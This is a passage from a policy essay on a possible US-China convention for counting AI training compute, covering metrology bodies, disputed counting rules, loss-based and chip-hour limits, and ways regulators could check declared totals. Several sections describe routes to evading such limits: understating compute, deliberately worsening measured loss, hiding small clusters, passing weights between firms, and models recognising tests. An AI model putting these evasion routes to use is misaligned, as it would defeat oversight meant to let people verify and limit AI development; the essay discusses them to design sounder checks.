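A published convention would survive a breakdown in relations better than most kinds of cooperation, because no government could withdraw the formula once others had read it. Cooperation that depends on continued data sharing is easier to end, as when Russia stopped sending data under New START.

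Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which the parties work on something jointly, from coordination, in which they pursue the same goal separately. If countries stopped collaborating on the convention, they could continue to coordinate. Each country could keep using the same list of items and publish its own changes, and researchers could still convert totals from one version to the other.

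However, a compute convention might stay reliable for only a year or two without someone to maintain it. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief doesn't mention rollouts, so a convention fixed that year would have needed an important addition by 2025.

Another objection is that the convention could do harm even if it worked, because people would see it as a step towards a cap on training. That fear has some basis, since nearly every law that counts training compute does so to apply a threshold, and governments adopted the formula for computer speed in export controls together with a limit. President Trump also openly opposed global rules that could constrain AI when he was in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). After the September summit,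 Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The drafters could leave every threshold figure out of the text and state that using the convention doesn't imply accepting a limit. That statement wouldn't satisfy people who oppose all compute thresholds, because a common unit would make a cap easier to write. But officials could cite it when defending the convention. Bessent defended the agreement on military AI in a similar way, saying that it had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

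The risk of seeming to accept a cap is mostly political and falls mainly on the American side. It would be much smaller for a technical document from two measurement institutes than for an announcement by two presidents.

### Can technical bodies do it alone?

The American and Chinese metrology institutes compare kilograms without asking their leaders. AI is more sensitive, and experts, particularly Chinese ones, would need permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that a "green light from the top in China" matters even if the dialogue is limited at first. Permission to work on definitions is still much easier to get than agreement on a limit, so the argument is weaker but still holds.

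A suitable body is harder to find. Judging by its name, the obvious candidate is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government AI institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

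China isn't a member of the network. After the network left it out at the start, China created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). The membership was the same in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). "Measurement" in the network's new name means testing what AI systems can do, so even if China joined, the network would have to widen its work to cover training compute.

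China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, founded it in Shanghai in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that the organisation had 38 members a month later, and that the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries they couldn't belong to both camps. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a standard from the other's organisation.

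National policies on standards are competitive too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House supports work on measuring and evaluating AI but also tells American officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. China published its own plan for global AI governance a few days later. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a summary from the American standards body, takes the plan as a sign that China wants to shape the rules. NIST's consortium of outside organisations, formerly the AI Safety Institute Consortium, is now called the NIST AI Consortium. Its six task groups cover measurement science and evaluation, but MeriTalk reports that the consortium also aims to promote American AI technology.

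Bucknall and colleagues accept that governments and companies use standards to advance their own interests. Their example is a World Trade Organization agreement that requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. They write that Chinese organisations pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, and that the agreement in practice lets China impose those standards on foreign companies. They consider such misuse an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

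The International Bureau of Weights and Measures is the best place to start, because both institutes already belong to its digital forum. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, in which both countries take part, could later turn a successful draft into a formal standard. The committee is less suitable for the first draft, because companies with a stake in the result can send their own experts.

### Rules that flatter one side

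Wherever the work happens, each side will notice which rules favour its own developers. In this invented example, one unit of compute is 10^24 FLOP. An American company uses 8 units to train in 4-bit and 4 to train in 16-bit, then another 3 to generate private synthetic data. A Chinese company uses 9 units to train in 16-bit on older chips, and buys a little text from a closed American model that took 40 units to train.

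| Rule | American company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Count every training operation equally | 12 | 9 |
| Weight training operations by bits, with 16-bit as the baseline | 6 | 9 |
| Count equally and add private synthetic data | 15 | 9 |
| Count equally and add the training of other companies' closed models | 12 | 49 |

Each delegation could defend its preferred rules on technical grounds, and both would be partly right, so experts would find this kind of dispute hard to settle.

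The lack of a joint limit lowers the risk because it is less obvious whether a high or low total looks better, whereas a company subject to a threshold wants a low one. A low total suggests efficient engineering and a high one suggests plentiful chips, and a government might want to advertise either.

The experts could also postpone the worst disputes by agreeing only on an itemised form, from which each government could calculate its preferred total. That would be useful but limited, because the two governments would share a set of records without agreeing on a total.

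### A minimal first step

The smallest useful project would have four parts and involve no companies. NIST and NIM could each send about five people, with a chair from a third country, and the group could probably finish within six months.

They would begin with a glossary in English and Chinese, because the word for compute is ambiguous in both languages. The Chinese word *suanli* (算力), like "compute" in English, can mean either the speed of installed machines or the total compute of a training run. The industry ministry's statistics use the first meaning, but Chinese journalists also use the second. The two governments have not yet publicly agreed on a name for the technology itself. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua's list of the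 same summit's outcomes refers only to AI.

Next, the group would list items such as pre-training, rollouts and discarded branches, and propose a rule for each. Where the two sides disagreed, they would print both versions with the reasons for each. Each institute would then apply the rules separately to an invented log and to the public records of two open models, one from each country. Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would make a good pair. DeepSeek has published its model's size and chip-hours but not its training data, so the institutes would also have to practise dealing with gaps.

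| Part | What each institute discloses | What a rival could learn about developers |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Its preferred wording | Nothing |
| Rules for each item | Its position and reasons | Perhaps which practices its developers want to protect |
| Invented log | Its working, software and totals | Nothing |
| Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | Its working, software and assumptions about missing records | Nothing beyond what the developers have published |

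Two restrictions would keep the disclosures this small. The institutes would use only public records, so DeepSeek wouldn't have to fill in the gaps for the Chinese team. They would run no tests on chips, for the reasons above.

The governments would only need to agree on a single sentence in the AI dialogue allowing the institutes to take part. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, though trade is likely to take up most of that meeting. If a joint announcement would look too much like a step towards a cap, the institutes could propose the work through the Bureau's forum, which would require only that neither government object.

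China might prefer a different participant. Bucknall and colleagues mention that a think tank under its industry ministry has already collected safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies. The think tank therefore knows the developers better than NIM does, which is a disadvantage for this first step because an institute that knows little about private training runs has little to leak.

The project could fail without doing much harm. If the two institutes applied the same written rules to the invented log and still got very different totals, the rules would need rewriting before anyone relied on them. If their totals matched on the invented log but not on DeepSeek-V3, the more likely cause would be missing records, which a better glossary wouldn't fix. Closed models would have to wait for a separate confidentiality agreement, and negotiating it would carry most of the risks that this project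 avoids.

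## What a common count could be used for

A common count of training compute is worth having only if the total still helps people judge a model. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models included some of the most capable of the year, which casts some doubt on how much the total helps.

### How accurate the total has to be

A common count has three main uses: comparing public claims, triggering legal duties and limiting training under an international agreement.

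Comparisons can still be useful when the totals contain large errors, as long as the errors are the same in each. On a chart of how training runs have grown over ten years, an error of a factor of two in a model's total is equivalent to only six months of growth. Claims about efficiency require more accuracy. If a company says it matched a rival's model with 30% less compute, both totals have to follow the same convention and be accurate to within a few per cent.

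For a legal duty, accuracy matters only near the threshold. Suppose a regulator receives totals spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. With the European Commission's 30% margin, the regulator can't be sure which side of 10^25 a model is on if its reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. That range contains 9% of the models. If the gap between conventions were sevenfold for every model, as it was for the invented model, 29% of the models would be above the threshold under one convention and below it under another.

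An international limit needs the most accurate count, because developers would plan their runs to finish just below it. Suppose two rivals both report 10^25 operations with a 30% margin of error. One might have used 7 × 10^24 and the other 1.3 × 10^25, or 1.9 times as much. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that difference equals about five months of growth. A sevenfold gap between counting conventions would equal about seventeen months.

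### Why compute has become a weaker guide to capability

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers were assuming larger pre-training runs would keep producing more capable models. Caputo thought that scaling up pre-training "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

Pre-training has since recovered. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But this hasn't made compute a better guide to capability, at least at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, says better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that loss is now a far better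 guide than total compute, according to a Chinese technology news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

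Some kinds of training also improve a model more per operation than others. The step from GPT-4o to o1 probably took little extra compute, but it raised scores from 48% to 77% in graduate-level science and from 50% to 95% in hard competition mathematics, according to Epoch AI. Those results are two years old, and o1's longer answers contributed to the gains, but the trend continued. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

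A company can also improve a finished model without training it further by letting it compute for longer on each answer or giving it better tools. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's model to outside tools and databases and makes it a much better programmer. Adding these tools doesn't change the model's training compute.

### What the count is still good for

Epoch AI makes many of these arguments against compute but still defends it as a way to choose which models to examine. Part of its defense is that the figure is known early and auditors can check it, which is also what first attracted lawmakers. Epoch AI adds that the figure can be compared across companies, which is true only if the companies count in the same way.

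Epoch AI notes that if better pre-training algorithms were the only problem, lawmakers could solve it by updating the thresholds from time to time. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 is one such update. IT之家 reports that McCandlish defended the lower threshold by saying that reliance on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. A lower threshold also covers more weak models, but that does little harm if the first duty is only to report the model and answer questions. New training methods are harder to handle because nobody knows how much capability an operation adds with each method.

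Capability tests avoid that problem, but they need a finished model, and good tests are becoming hard to write. In the METR capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company keeps to itself. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in November 2026 that scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, while its best public model scored 179.4. If the law had required Anthropic to report planned compute, a regulator could have known about the internal model's training run before it started.

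A common count would also help researchers measure how fast algorithms are improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's chart of loss over time but would like to see training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead. That chart would help separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. To include several companies on it, researchers would need totals counted the same way.

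### Limits based on pre-training loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use pre-training loss to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

Raschka explains that this loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a text of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. GPT-4o's loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code was about 0.904, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−0.904, or 40%. 机器之心 gives losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model, which correspond to 47% and 48%.

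Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and colleagues estimate that loss has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months, leaving developers very little time to negotiate a limit at that level.

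Loss covers a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do. Developers can use it as a warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet, and they can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

Kaplan answered on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table uses OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, as 机器之心 reports them.

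| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Training compute is a slightly better measure here, since a total that included rollouts would rise from GPT-4o to o3. But a compute limit could also have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5.

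Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it needs to be, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training. This would do them almost no commercial harm, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen et al. would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

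The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous, because heavier reinforcement learning amplifies any flaw in the rewards. In Anthropic's automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the model with the smallest base, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the one with the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score.

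Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit lasted. If the limit ended, or someone stole the algorithms, progress could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, because even a delay would give people more time.

A loss limit would need its own common definitions, starting with the unit of text. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 200 on a passage of 1,000 characters. One splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.80. The other splits it into 320 tokens and gets 0.625 per token, although it predicted the passage no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit per token would treat the two companies differently. Dividing by characters solves this, since both models in the example then get 0.20.

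The companies would also have to use the same text. Faisal notes that the published curves for Anthropic and OpenAI use different data and units, so only their shapes are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's sample of code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape itself may be partly an artefact. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. It would have to stay secret, because a developer who knew the text could train a model to do badly on it.

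### Counting all of a company's chip-hours

Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. Their log divides the chip-hours for all work into categories such as serving customers, checking for misuse and research on capabilities. In their example, research on capabilities takes 66% of the compute without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. The company would publish its figures about every two weeks.

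This approach covers the experiments that produce better algorithms, which a count for each model mostly misses. It also avoids having to divide failed experiments between models, though somebody has to decide what each job was for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count too much rather than too little, but would ignore activities that use hardly any compute. They admit that counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest definition, but they want to leave companies room for safety research and for serving customers.

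A total in chip-hours also needs a rule for adding up different chips, usually one that converts them to H100-equivalents. The choice of rule can change the total a lot. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 H100s and does research with 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, all running around the clock. The table converts them using the peak speeds given earlier, which are preliminary for Rubin.

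| Basis for conversion | One B200 in H100s | One Rubin in H100s | Research share of the company's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.2 | 4.0 | 67% |
| 8-bit speed | 2.3 | 8.8 | 82% |
| Fastest format on each chip | 4.5 | 17.7 | 90% |

The American export metric gives the same ratios as the 8-bit row. None of the three is right for all work. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its peak speed hardly matters. Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish the ratios it used. Metrology institutes could do better by running the same training and generation jobs on every type of chip, including Chinese ones, and publishing a fixed table of ratios.

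According to 机器之心, Kaplan would have developers keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A capability score also needs definitions, including which settings to test models with. In the comparison above, Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings.

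| Quantity | What a common definition has to settle | When the figure is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Boundary, precision, method of estimation | Roughly, before training | Misses better algorithms and tools |
| Pre-training loss | Test text, unit of length, point in training | After pre-training | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Chip-hours by purpose | Conversion between chips, purpose of each job | Every few weeks | Doesn't identify the dangerous model |
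| Capability score | Tests, tools, time allowed per answer | After training | Tests become too easy, and models may recognise them |

### Checking a declared total

Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. A regulator can check the figure in three ways.

One use of a common count is to compare the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates. This works only if the utilisation figure comes from chip counters, because otherwise both estimates may be the same calculation. The comparison is good for finding mistakes but less good for finding lies, since a developer who wants to hide a whole stage of training can leave it out of both estimates.

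The records of the company that rented out the chips are a better check on the declared total. If they show 8 million H100-hours, the total implies 32% utilisation in 16-bit, which is normal. If they show 25 million, it implies 10%, so either the run was very inefficient or the chips did other work that the regulator should ask about. However, the records give only an upper limit on the compute from those chips, and a developer might rent from several companies but show the invoices from only one. If a developer owns its data centres, there are no rental records to check.

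The third check is to compare the model's performance with that of models whose compute is known. If it performs like models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its developer is either unusually efficient or has understated its compute. This check has become much weaker because efficiency now varies so much between developers. A surprising score could justify an inspection but couldn't prove that the declaration was false.

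Chip-hour accounting also needs a check on whether the company has classified its work honestly. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects classified as outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute was actually spent on capabilities research, the sample would include some of it 96% of the time. If the true share were 2%, the chance would be only 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the work from its description, and computing done outside the company wouldn't appear in the sample.

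Dean and Larsen also want companies to report through a channel that punishes false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California requires and move to financial disclosures later. They accept that executives could still lie or be misled by their staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to 机器之心. Such access would make a false total much harder to sustain, but the United States and China are unlikely to grant it to each other's inspectors.

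### Agreements that would limit training

Many plans for an international slowdown depend on compute. One example backslashN gives is Plan A, which assumed that it would be safe to publish better algorithms as long as someone monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that Anthropic's low totals undermine this assumption. At 35% utilisation, a 100-day training run needs about 33,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 3,300 to reach 10^25. Spread over a year, the smaller run needs just over 900, and a cluster of that size is much easier to hide.

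Plan A, as backslashN describes it, doesn't need a rule for counting each model's compute, because it depends on the size of clusters. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted governments to register large training runs but didn't define how to count the compute. The limits proposed in late 2026 use other quantities. Pachocki uses loss, and Dean and Larsen use chip-hours.

A treaty that set its limit in FLOP would have to include the counting rules in its text or an annex. Without them, the parties could disagree about whether a model exceeded the limit, much as the American and Soviet governments disagreed about the size of nuclear tests. The rules would also have to count inherited compute, meaning the compute already used to train the weights a developer starts from. Otherwise, under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and hand the weights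 to another company, which could train it with another 9 × 10^24.

A fixed limit would also weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, then after two years a limit of 10^25 would allow models that would have needed 9 × 10^25 when the treaty was signed. The parties could lower the limit every year to compensate, but they would need consistent totals from many models to know by how much.
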